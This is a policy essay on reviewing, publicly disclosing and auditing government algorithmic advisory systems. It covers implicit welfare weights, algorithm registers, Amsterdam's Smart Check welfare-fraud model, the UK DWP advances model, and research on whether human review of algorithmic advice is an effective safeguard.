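If the agency submits only the proposed model and the baseline, the reviewer sees a hard choice. The proposed model beats the baseline without weights but loses to it once η passes 0.83, so officials would have to settle how much more a dollar is worth to a poorer household. The revised model ranks first for any η between 0.26 and 1.63. This removes most of the need to settle that question, since officials who favour 0.5 and officials who favour 1.5 can both accept the revised model.

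The alternatives may therefore be more useful to a reviewer than the weights, but an agency has an obvious reason to submit weak alternatives. The order addresses this by including alternatives that the public has identified. A reviewer with a working copy of the system could also build an alternative. Canada's peer reviewers, by contrast, are not required to rerun the system.

Agencies could do most of this now. Acland argues that distributional weighting is feasible for many of them, and it should be easier for software that already stores each applicant's income.

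### When to withhold approval

The reviewer should send the system back if the file is incomplete, if a rerun does not reproduce the agency's figures, or if any weight or threshold lacks an accountable official's approval. The reviewer should also send it back if one group gets less than another at the same level of need and the agency does not explain why, or if an alternative at the same cost would leave one group better off and no group worse off.

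The reviewer should not withhold approval merely because it would have picked a different η. An official who wants to count every dollar equally can choose the proposed insulation model, but should have to sign for that choice, and the file should state that poorer households would lose $4 million.

### What should trigger a new review

A regulation stays the same until the agency amends it, but software can change every month. A change to the target variable, threshold, training data, model version or prompt should at least require a test on a fixed set of past cases. If the results barely change, the agency can record them and keep using the system. If a group's share of the money changes by more than a limit set in advance, say one percentage point, the system goes back to the reviewer. The limit is a matter of judgement and should be tighter where losing support does more harm.

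The agency should compare each update with the version the reviewer last approved. Otherwise it could make five updates that each cut a district's share by 0.8 points, and the district would lose 4 points without any single update reaching the limit.

Some triggers for a new review lie outside the software. A budget cut can move the cut-off from applicants in mild need to applicants in serious need, and a penalty like the one for SNAP payment errors can give officials a new reason to prefer one kind of mistake over another. Having approval expire after a fixed period, perhaps three years, would catch changes that nobody noticed.

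### Objections to a new reviewer

OIRA complains in its own memorandum that procedure makes regulation slow to change, and an agency that finds its model refusing eligible families shouldn't have to wait up to 90 days for review before fixing it. The 1993 order already has a shorter limit for material that OIRA has seen before and an exception for emergencies, so an agency could make an urgent correction at once and submit the file afterwards. Thorough review need not be slow. When OIRA was returning rules at a record rate, the number of reviews over the 90-day limit fell from the usual 15 to 20 at any time to almost none, according to OMB, which was reporting on its own performance.

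If a reviewer's missed deadline counts as approval, an agency can launch a system that nobody has examined, but if it counts as refusal, the reviewer can block a system by doing nothing. A reasonable compromise is to let the minister launch the system after the deadline, with a public notice that the review was not finished. The review period should start only when the file is complete.

Shapiro writes that when analysis conflicted with what a President wanted, the President's preference almost always won, and concludes that such analysis can survive only outside the executive branch. This suggests that the reviewer of an advisory system should answer to the legislature, as GAO does. Ministers could still overrule the reviewer, as British ministers can overrule their own reviewer, but would have to do so in public and under their own names. Politicians are entitled to choose the weights,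 but they have no similar claim to decide whether the agency's figures are correct.

**Neglect of unpriced effects.** A reviewer who works from tables may favour savings on energy bills over effects that nobody can price, such as the dignity of not having to prove one's poverty to a caseworker. The agency can report many of these effects in the file in their own units, such as days out of home or hospital admissions avoided. For effects that it cannot report this way, it can calculate how much they would have to be worth to change the choice. Without weights, the revised insulation model is $1 million behind the proposed one. If the revised model also spares 10,000 applicants an intrusive interview, officials can decide whether avoiding the interview is worth $100 to each applicant. The agency should apply the same list of unpriced effects to every option, because otherwise it will tend to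 remember only those that favour the option it prefers.

**Lack of technical staff** is the hardest objection to answer. By about 2017, OIRA had lost nearly half the staff it had in 1981, while its duties had grown. The Mercatus Center argues that the office needs more people trained in cost-benefit analysis, more time, and the ability to verify independently what agencies tell it. Robinson adds that universities rarely teach the subject in any depth and that agencies have few experienced economists of their own. A reviewer of advisory systems would also need people who can test models, and the Department of Veterans Affairs alone had 90 high-impact uses of AI this year.

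The agency can do most of the analysis if the reviewer sets the format and reruns a sample. Small systems could get a short check, while those that move a lot of money or decide whether someone can eat or stay housed could get a full review. Robinson's proposal for a central collection of completed analyses would help, since a reviewer who has seen one state's software for checking food benefits will know where to look in another's. But a government that won't pay for even a few competent reviewers should not call the result independent review, because a reviewer who can't rerun the system has to rely on the agency's own results.

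## What to disclose, to whom and when

A reviewer's file would show how a system treats each affected group, but most people in those groups will never see the file. They are more likely to find an entry in a public register, if the agency has published one.

### What four registers contain

| Register | Who has to publish | What comes closest to showing how it weighs groups |
|---|---|---|
| US inventory of AI uses | Federal agencies, by law, except Defense and intelligence | Which demographic variables the AI uses as inputs |
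| UK algorithmic transparency records | Central departments and some other public bodies, by government policy | How the tool affects decisions |
| Dutch algorithm register | No legal duty as of September 2025 | A description of the algorithm and the type of impact assessment |
| Canada's published assessments | Federal institutions under the directive | Whether the department tested performance for different groups |

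OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* lists every field in the American inventory. Agencies describe the problem they want to solve, the expected benefits, the outputs and the training data, but they don't have to report weights, error rates or how often officials reject the advice. The question about demographic variables covers only those the model uses explicitly. The health software that ranked patients by cost did not use race as an input, so its owner could truthfully have answered "none".

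Agencies must answer more questions about an AI use, including one about its potential impacts, if they have fully deployed it and class it as high-impact. Only 12% of the roughly 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventory were high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies had presumed another 110 to be high-impact and then decided they were not.

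FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) marked just two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high impact. One of the unmarked uses, which HHS had not yet deployed, would read essays from nursing scholarship applicants and "do the first cut at scoring". Readers would especially want the extra answers about software that scores people for public money.

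### Two entries

HHS's *Grant Spend Health Analysis*, an entry in the 2024 inventory, describes a tool in development that would predict which grants are likely to be underspent. The entry gives the target variable and the data sources (federal payment records and the government's register of recipients), which is more than many vendors disclose.

But readers can't tell from the entry what officials will do with a flagged grant. Officials might offer the grantee help or take the money back, and these would have opposite effects on the people the grant serves. Readers also can't tell whether the tool flags small or rural grantees more often. The entry lists "N/A" under demographic variables, which could mean the model uses none or the department thought the question irrelevant.

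The entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register describes a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate choose which new health care providers to inspect first, using a form the providers fill in. It lists the algorithm as impactful, in use and covered by a data protection assessment. Because a decision tree follows rules that people wrote, the inspectorate could publish its priorities as a short list of questions. The entry doesn't include these questions, so readers can't tell from it whether a new home for elderly people is inspected before a new clinic for children.

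### How complete the registers are

Britain's experience suggests that voluntary registers stay nearly empty. The government has run its register since 2022 and made it mandatory for central departments in 2024. By May 2025 the register held 59 records, 53 of which departments had added in the previous 12 months, according to the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The total has since reached 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

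By the end of 2025, UK government departments had published records for every relevant tool they had identified by March that year. The government's *Working in the open* says this gives "a full picture" of central government services. That overstates the coverage, because the publication target left out arm's-length bodies, the semi-independent agencies that run many services, and included only tools that departments had identified. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) describes the British system as self-declared, without review or verification.

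The Dutch register is larger but probably further from complete. Open State (2024), a Dutch transparency group, estimated that after two years the register contained 2% of the government's impactful algorithms. It has since grown quickly, from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 to 1,421 the following April (Dutch Algorithm Register, *Dashboard*, 2026). Yet if the estimate was right, even a fivefold increase would bring the share to only 10%. In September 2025 the government was still reporting to parliament on whether registration should become a legal duty (Dutch Ministry of the Interior, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025).

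American totals are hard to interpret because they depend on definitions. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 in a year, and the agency told FedScoop that it had changed its reporting rather than its use of AI. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) reports that NASA's total had fallen the year before, after a clarification of what counts as research.

The inventory has nonetheless revealed some important tools. HHS listed the software that checks grants against the president's orders on diversity, and named Palantir as the vendor. But many other fields in the department's inventory were blank or marked as sensitive, and only one entry gave the location of its privacy assessment (FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*).

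### Whether anyone reads them

Few members of the public seem likely to examine what is disclosed. When the British government asked people about algorithmic transparency in 2021, it concluded that the subject was "a very low engagement topic" (UK government's *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*). Participants still wanted the information to be available and expected journalists and researchers to examine it for them.

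FedScoop compared two years of entries in the HHS inventory and found that HHS had dropped the stricter risk label from three tools. It also found that one entry about child safety reports no longer mentioned that AI would recommend which reports to read first. Such comparisons depend on each tool keeping the same identifier from year to year, but the latest HHS inventory has no identifiers.

Researchers who need more information than the Dutch algorithm register offers can face long waits. Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights group, asked the ten largest Dutch cities for the impact assessments of their algorithms, and eight missed the legal deadline for a decision. In the Ministry of the Interior's *Rapportage Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister*, the register's users asked for fewer empty and badly completed fields.

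I would judge a register more by whether a journalist or a local charity could use an entry to find out who loses than by how many entries it has.

 

*Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (2026) similarly argues for measuring results such as wrongful denials and waiting times.

### A one-page disclosure

An agency could fit most of the missing information on one page. The example below is for an invented tool that ranks applications to a climate fund for protecting homes from extreme heat.

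| Cool Homes Fund | How the ranking tool works |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Recommends which housing projects should share $40 million a year for shutters, insulation and ventilation. Officials decide. |
| Target variable | Nights above 27°C indoors that a project would prevent over ten years, per $1,000 of grant. This does not measure illness. |
| Stated weights | A night counts 1.5 for a household with someone over 75, and 1 for any other. The climate minister adopted these weights on 3 March 2026. |
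| Estimated implicit weight | A night in a rural home counts 0.80 times as much as one in a similar urban home (95% interval 0.68 to 0.93). Measuring benefit in degrees instead of nights gives 0.88. |
| Switching value | Harbour Court gets the last grant and Mill Lane just misses. They would swap if the weight for over-75s fell below 1.33. |
| Dangerously hot homes that the tool rated safe | Urban 12% (36 of 300), rural 21% (42 of 200) |
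| Safe homes that the tool rated dangerously hot | Urban 9% (27 of 300), rural 8% (16 of 200) |
| Version history | 2.0 (3 March 2026) added the weight for over-75s. 2.1 (1 June 2026) added new weather data, and the rural share of recommended money rose from 17% to 18%. |
| Departures from the advice | Officials changed 46 of 920 recommendations (5%) in the past year. |
| Known gap | No data on tenants whose landlords never applied. |

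The two projects at the cut-off cost the same. Harbour Court would prevent 4,000 hot nights for households with someone over 75 and 2,000 for others, which comes to 8,000 after weighting. Mill Lane would prevent 1,000 and 6,000, which comes to 7,500.

Under the stated weights alone, Harbour Court should win. But if Mill Lane is a village and the tool undervalues it as much as it does rural homes in general, its total should be 7,500 / 0.80, or 9,375, which is higher than Harbour Court's. Mill Lane would win at any weight in the 95% interval, since even 0.93 gives 8,065. Its residents could make this argument only if the agency had published the implicit weight as well as the stated ones.

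An error rate for a group of six households could identify a family, so the agency should merge very small groups on the public page and give the auditor the separate figures. It should also publish estimates that are too imprecise to support a conclusion, with their uncertainty intervals, because leaving them out would suggest that nobody had tried to measure them.

### Who needs the information, and by when

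The public needs a draft of the page before the agency signs a contract or trains a model, while the target variable is still easy to change. The agency can add the error rates and implicit weights after a pilot, but before the full launch. An annual inventory is too slow for this schedule. The agency should update the page whenever it changes the system.

A person who has lost a grant or a benefit needs a short explanation of which of their data the system used, how they scored, where the cut-off was, and what would have changed the result. The agency should send it with the decision. If people have 30 days to appeal and the agency takes 28 days to explain the decision, they have two days left to find help and write the appeal.

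An auditor or a court needs the working system, the underlying data, the logs and every past version. The auditor needs them before launch, but a court may need them years later, so the agency should keep them for at least as long as anyone can bring a claim.

### The European ruling on explanations

EU law already gives some people a right to an explanation. A woman in Austria, whom the court calls CK, could not get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, the company gave her a score that indicated very good credit, and said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting".

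In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a woman was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The company also had to explain why the real result differed from the one it had sent her.

The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. A tenant refused by the heat fund might be told, "Your building would have qualified if our records had shown 12 more hot nights a year."

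The court also held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access in such cases.

The ruling's reach over advisory systems is limited because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A system can still fall under the rule when an official is involved. Dun & Bradstreet only supplied the score, and in an earlier case, *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the same court had held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. But if an official seriously considers the whole file, the decision probably falls outside the rule.

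The right also belongs to individuals and concerns their own data, so it would not help Mill Lane as a village or show CK how the company treated other people. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the company to provide the scores it produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. Those scores could reveal a difference between groups, but under the ruling, a court or authority would have to see other people's protected data first and decide what to pass on.

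### Objections to disclosure

Vendors will say that disclosure gives away their trade secrets. That can be true of code, but the page for the heat fund contains no trade secrets. The minister chose the stated weights, and an auditor can estimate the implicit ones from the tool's recommendations. An agency should put the right to publish these figures in the contract, before the vendor has any leverage. If something is secret, the European approach of showing it to a court or authority is better than withholding it from everyone. OMB sensibly requires agencies to leave out only the details they cannot release, and forbids them to withhold an entry to avoid embarrassment.

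**Gaming by applicants** is a more serious worry in some programmes than in others, depending largely on how easily an applicant can fake the input. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* accepts gaming as a reason to withhold information. A landlord can't change the local weather, and an official can check a claim that an 80-year-old lives in the building. But if a tool searches applications for certain words, applicants who know the list will avoid them, which is as much an argument against using the tool as against disclosing the list.

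Some applicants can game secret scoring rules more easily than others. A consultant who handles 200 applications a year can work out what scores well, while a village that applies once cannot. Secrecy is most justified in fraud detection, because publishing the exact warning signs would help people avoid them. Even there, an agency can publish the rate of false accusations for each group and show the warning signs only to the auditor.

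Agency lawyers may worry more about legal exposure, but measuring a tool's weights can reduce it. An agency that finds its tool undervalues disabled applicants can fix the problem before more people have grounds to sue. After the humanities ruling on protected characteristics, which Epstein Becker Green's *Defunding DEI Hits a Legal Wall* discusses, a cautious lawyer might still think it safer not to measure any weight that touches race or disability. But measuring a weight is different from adopting one, and secrecy did not protect the government in that case, because the court ordered it to produce the ChatGPT material.

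Publishing an unfavourable estimate gives an agency's opponents evidence, and some agencies will avoid audits for that reason. Legislatures could reduce this problem by giving agencies that report a fault to their auditor a short period, perhaps six months, to correct it before the estimate is published. People who lost money in the meantime should keep their right to claim it.

The last objection is that **vagueness helps people agree**. A council might vote unanimously to "put the most vulnerable first" because some members are thinking of poor families and others of elderly people. If it had to give each group a numerical weight, the vote might fail and nobody would get any help. A vague instruction works fairly well when a committee awards the grants, since its members can settle their differences one case at a time. Software needs the weights before the first case, so a vague instruction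 leaves the vendor to choose them.

Council members may not have to agree on why older people should count for more, though. In the heat fund, any weight above 1.33 for over-75s puts Harbour Court ahead of Mill Lane, and members with different reasons can all vote for 1.5.

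## Auditing the system and the officials who use it

Tests on past cases can't fully predict how a system will treat new ones. After launch, different people apply, vendors send updates, and officials learn to trust the advice or ignore it. The error rates on the heat fund's page could be accurate in March but badly wrong by December. An audit during use checks what happens to real applicants, so it has to cover the officials as well as the software.

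### How to audit a system in use

1. Obtain the scores, the version of the system, the officials' decisions and what happened afterwards, with enough information about applicants to sort them into affected groups.
2. Check a random sample of the cases that the system did not pick out.
3. Compare errors and outcomes by group, with uncertainty intervals, and do the same for the process that the system replaced.
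4. Re-estimate the welfare weights, as in the PROGRESA study, once from the recommendations and once from the officials' final decisions.
5. Repeat the comparison after each update, first on a fixed set of past cases and then on the first few weeks of real ones.
6. Report to a named person who can stop the system, and agree beforehand which results would lead them to do so.

Agencies often skip the random sample because it means investigating people whom nobody suspects. Suppose a system flags 100 of 1,000 applications and officials find mistakes in 40 of the 100. If an auditor then checks 90 of the other 900 at random and finds mistakes in 9, the system has probably missed about 90, more than twice as many as it caught. Without the sample, the auditor can count the false alarms but can't estimate how many mistakes the system missed.

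### Amsterdam's Smart Check

An investigation published in June 2025 gives an unusually full account of Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam built to screen welfare applications and that failed its audit. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the technical findings, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story of the people involved.

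Caseworkers in Amsterdam pass doubtful applications to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model that would flag fewer people and be right more often, and it hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

The city took a lot of care with the model, which used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose reasoning people can follow, and the consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project. But the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients, objected. It persuaded the city to drop some variables, then in March 2022 asked it to stop the project, arguing that a model was disproportionate when only about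 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Before using it, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city also ran the test on its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they erred in the opposite direction.

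To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among past applicants who had merited investigation, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among applicants who had not merited investigation, it did the reverse. When the city repeated the test, most of the gap between nationalities had disappeared.

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model, this time with real consequences. The model was again biased, but in the opposite direction.

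| Who made the choice | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Corrected model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

The model also flagged more people than before, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. If 7% was also the share of applicants who merited investigation, someone who scored 0.56, the model's threshold, would have had about a 9% chance of being one of them.

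In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### How much the pilot could show

Nobody has fully explained the reversal, and part of it may be chance. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. Suppose it wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points, which includes zero. The city would have needed about 3,200 applicants of each sex, four times as many as it had, to detect a gap of that size reliably.

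Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, which was reasonable given these numbers. But that would have subjected more applicants to real investigations based on a model that caught no more mistakes than the caseworkers did. Groot Wassink was right to stop, because the city had promised a fairer and more accurate process and the pilot showed neither. An agency can avoid this position by working out the sample size beforehand and, for instance, extending the period in which experts check flagged cases without consequences for applicants.

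Stopping did not make the process fair, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

Lighthouse Reports found that the original model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that the city's correction, reweighting by nationality, widened the gap. The city had not tested the model for bias against parents. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch register, the Municipality of Amsterdam still claims that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do, although it last edited the entry in September 2025, two years after the pilot.

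The investigation also shows how outsiders can audit a system without seeing personal records. European privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so the journalists wrote the tests, city staff ran them on the real records, and the city sent back only the totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes. This required trust, and it didn't go perfectly, since the city could not reproduce its original division of the data for training and testing. But other agencies that refuse audits on privacy grounds could do the same.

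A national audit office normally has a legal right to see government records, so it doesn't have to rely on goodwill. The Netherlands Court of Audit, whose framework Amsterdam used, applied that framework to nine government algorithms in an audit published in May 2022. Only three met all of the basic requirements.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Amsterdam's result depends on the measure the city chose. The city tried to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would fall evenly on them. Lighthouse Reports calculated that measure and three other common ones for the original model.

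| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of applicants the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Chance of a flag for an applicant who had done nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

A defender of the model could cite the last row to argue that it was, if anything, harder on Dutch people, and a critic could cite any of the other rows against it. Both would be quoting correct figures for the same model and applicants.

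The measures conflict because the share of applicants whose applications merited investigation differs between the two groups. The figures imply that this share was about 47 in every 100 for Dutch applicants and 60 in every 100 for non-Dutch applicants, which leaves 53 and 40 blameless people. Suppose the city reduced wrongful flags to 14 per 100 applicants in both groups. A blameless Dutch applicant would then have a 26% chance of being flagged (14 out of 53), and a blameless non-Dutch applicant a 35% chance (14 out of 40). If the city instead equalised those chances at 26%, it would wrongly flag 14 in 100 Dutch applicants and 10 in 100 non-Dutch applicants.

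As long as a model makes mistakes and the groups differ in this way, it can't close every gap between them, so someone has to choose which gap matters most. Lighthouse Reports goes a little too far in concluding that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, and a model that made no mistakes would produce no false alarms for any group.

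A model can also pass one or more of these measures and still have unacceptable weights. Each of the four rows is calculated as if the experts' or caseworkers' judgements were correct. If caseworkers were quicker to find fault with migrants' paperwork, the 60 in 100 is too high, and some flags counted as correct were wrong. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation.

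The measures count mistakes but not how much harm each one does. If a needless investigation delays payment by two days for most people but by six weeks for people with irregular incomes, the same number of mistakes does far more harm to the second group. The measures also don't test whether the agency flags too many people overall. A system that wrongly accuses 30% of every group passes the city's test perfectly, though its threshold may put almost no weight on the harm of a false accusation.

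Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, would rather address the deeper causes of discrimination than optimise a system afterwards. An auditor usually can't address those causes, but can at least publish all four measures with the counts behind them and ask the responsible official to explain in writing why one should take priority.

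### British checks on benefit advances

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. Since May 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to flag requests that may be fraudulent, and a member of staff then approves or declines each one.

Outsiders had to push for figures on who gets flagged. An early report by the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits central government for Parliament, mentioned some evidence of bias towards older claimants (UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*). DWP's analysis in February 2024 found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned of it through a freedom of information request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity (Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness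 analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*). DWP promised to publish such analysis after a committee of MPs criticised it for not doing enough to understand the model's effects (Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*).

The promised analysis, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), appeared in July 2025 and covers the previous financial year. It compares groups by how often the model referred them to staff and how often staff then confirmed fraud. A value of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

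| Group | Comparison group | Referred by the model | Fraud confirmed, if referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No illness reported | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figures for older claimants are clearly bad, since the model referred them far more often and was right far less often. Because of the results on age and nationality, DWP decided to retrain the model but keep using it in the meantime.

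Whether the model passes on nationality depends on the measure. Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as likely to be right as those of UK nationals, so the model passes when judged by the share of referrals that are wrong. It fails badly by Amsterdam's measure, because a model that refers one group 2.27 times as often as another, and is wrong about the same share of the time, wrongly refers people in that group about 2.3 times as often.

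DWP counts the result for couples as a good outcome because both figures are below 1. I find this hard to accept, because the model referred couples 83% as often as single people, while multiplying the two figures shows that staff confirmed about a fifth as much fraud per request from couples. Checking only whether both figures fall on the same side of 1 misses this gap.

The analysis also has large gaps. Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could test, because too few of the people the model referred had answered the optional equality questions. DWP used answers to other questions, such as those about illness, but warns that these answers can't stand in for the protected characteristics.

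The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (October 2025) covers DWP's wider effort against overpayments, which it puts at £9.5 billion a year. Its summary, *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, repeats DWP's finding that the model refers too many older people and non-UK nationals, and estimates that the model had saved £4.4 million. In a letter to MPs that December, DWP put the direct saving at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff had rejected. That is roughly £700 per rejected request, in a scheme that pays out £800 million a year. DWP argues that its controls as a whole have indirectly prevented much more fraud.

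Other checks have been weaker. The IMA, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry into the model in August 2026. According to the IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it was reassured partly because DWP had shown it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. But Smart Check did not use nationality either, and its first version was still biased by nationality. DWP's figures cover all non-UK nationals together, so they don't show whether EU citizens are at a disadvantage, and the IMA should have asked for a separate figure before closing its inquiry.

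The same autumn, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and what the results were for each protected characteristic. The minister gave no figures and replied that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)). That statement may be literally true, since the advances model refers requests to staff for review, but it does not show what the results were for each group.

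All these bodies can ask questions, but DWP itself decided the model should stay in use. In Amsterdam, the results went to a politician who had to defend them in the council chamber. This difference will soon matter more, because DWP is now testing AI to choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review. The review programme had already covered 1.15 million claims by March 2025. DWP says staff will make all the decisions (IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026)).

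### Whether a human decision is a safeguard

Agencies often give that answer. DWP calls human review "the ultimate safeguard", and Amsterdam promises "meaningful human intervention" in its register entry. The value of this review depends on how often officials notice bad advice and change it. Most of the evidence on this predates 2025 and concerns scores rather than chatbots, so it is best read as a record of earlier systems, not a guide to current ones.

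The best-known figure for how often officials overrule such a system comes from Poland. From 2014, its job centres used a computerised interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a 2015 report by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz, they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018, and the government abolished it in 2019.

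The 0.58% is strong evidence that the clerks were rubber-stamping, but not quite proof, though people usually cite it as proof. If the computer chose the wrong profile for 10% of people, the clerks corrected at most 6% of its mistakes. If it was wrong for only 1%, they might have caught more than half. The figure could also miss some resistance, since a clerk who expected a result they disliked could have influenced the answers during the interview.

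In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In one of the experiments with members of the public, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because their experiment came soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud.

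Advice can also change what officials care about. In a 2021 experiment, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about bail and government home loans. Showing them an algorithm's risk score made their predictions more accurate. But it also made them more cautious about risk in the loan decisions, and this shift alone reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. This is the most worrying result for an auditor of welfare weights, because the score changed the weights people applied even though they still made every decision themselves. Estimating the weights from officials' final decisions before and after launch would detect such a shift.

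There is less evidence on written advice from language models. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors ChatGPT's suggestions on six medical cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. That group's diagnostic accuracy was 73%, against 85% for the others, although all of the doctors had been trained to use AI. The trial was small and did not involve public spending, but it gives reason to doubt that an agency can rely on training to stop staff from trusting a chatbot too much, as Amsterdam did with its model.

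Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies and concluded, more broadly, that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies assign them. Green argued that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and shift blame from the agency to the front-line official. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve it.

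### When staff did correct the scores

The best counter-evidence comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff who take calls about possible child abuse see a risk score and decide whether to open an investigation. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compare the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen. They report that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval.

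A later study of the same tool, by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues in 2022, found that staff also reduced racial disparity. The gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children was 9% with staff deciding, and would have been 20% if the county had followed the algorithm alone.

These results show that whether Green's pessimism is justified depends on the circumstances, though they don't refute him. The staff in Allegheny had heard the caller describe what was happening to the child, which the score did not take into account, so they had their own grounds for doubting a score. A clerk who sees only a profile and the answers behind it has much less to go on. An agency that wants to count human review as a safeguard should be able to name the information its officials have that its software lacks.

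DWP has tried a different approach with the advances model. Staff don't see a risk score and aren't told that the model made the referral. DWP also mixes in a random sample of requests that the model rated as low risk. Staff therefore can't simply defer to the model, and DWP gets a fairer measure of how often the model is right. The random sample makes some people with requests rated as low risk wait for a review, though the median delay for requests that the model flagged and staff then approved was only one day.

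This works when the official can judge the whole case from scratch, but it would not work for a ranking of 4,000 grant applications, where the agency bought the software because nobody has time to review each one that way.

### What to log, and when to look closer

For each case, the agency should record:

- the recommendation, the version of the system, and exactly what the official saw
- the final decision, and a short reason if it differs from the advice
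- how long the official had the case open
- for a random sample, what the official would have decided before seeing the advice
- any later correction, complaint or appeal, and its result

Auditors also need each applicant's affected group, but the agency can store that separately so that officials don't see it.

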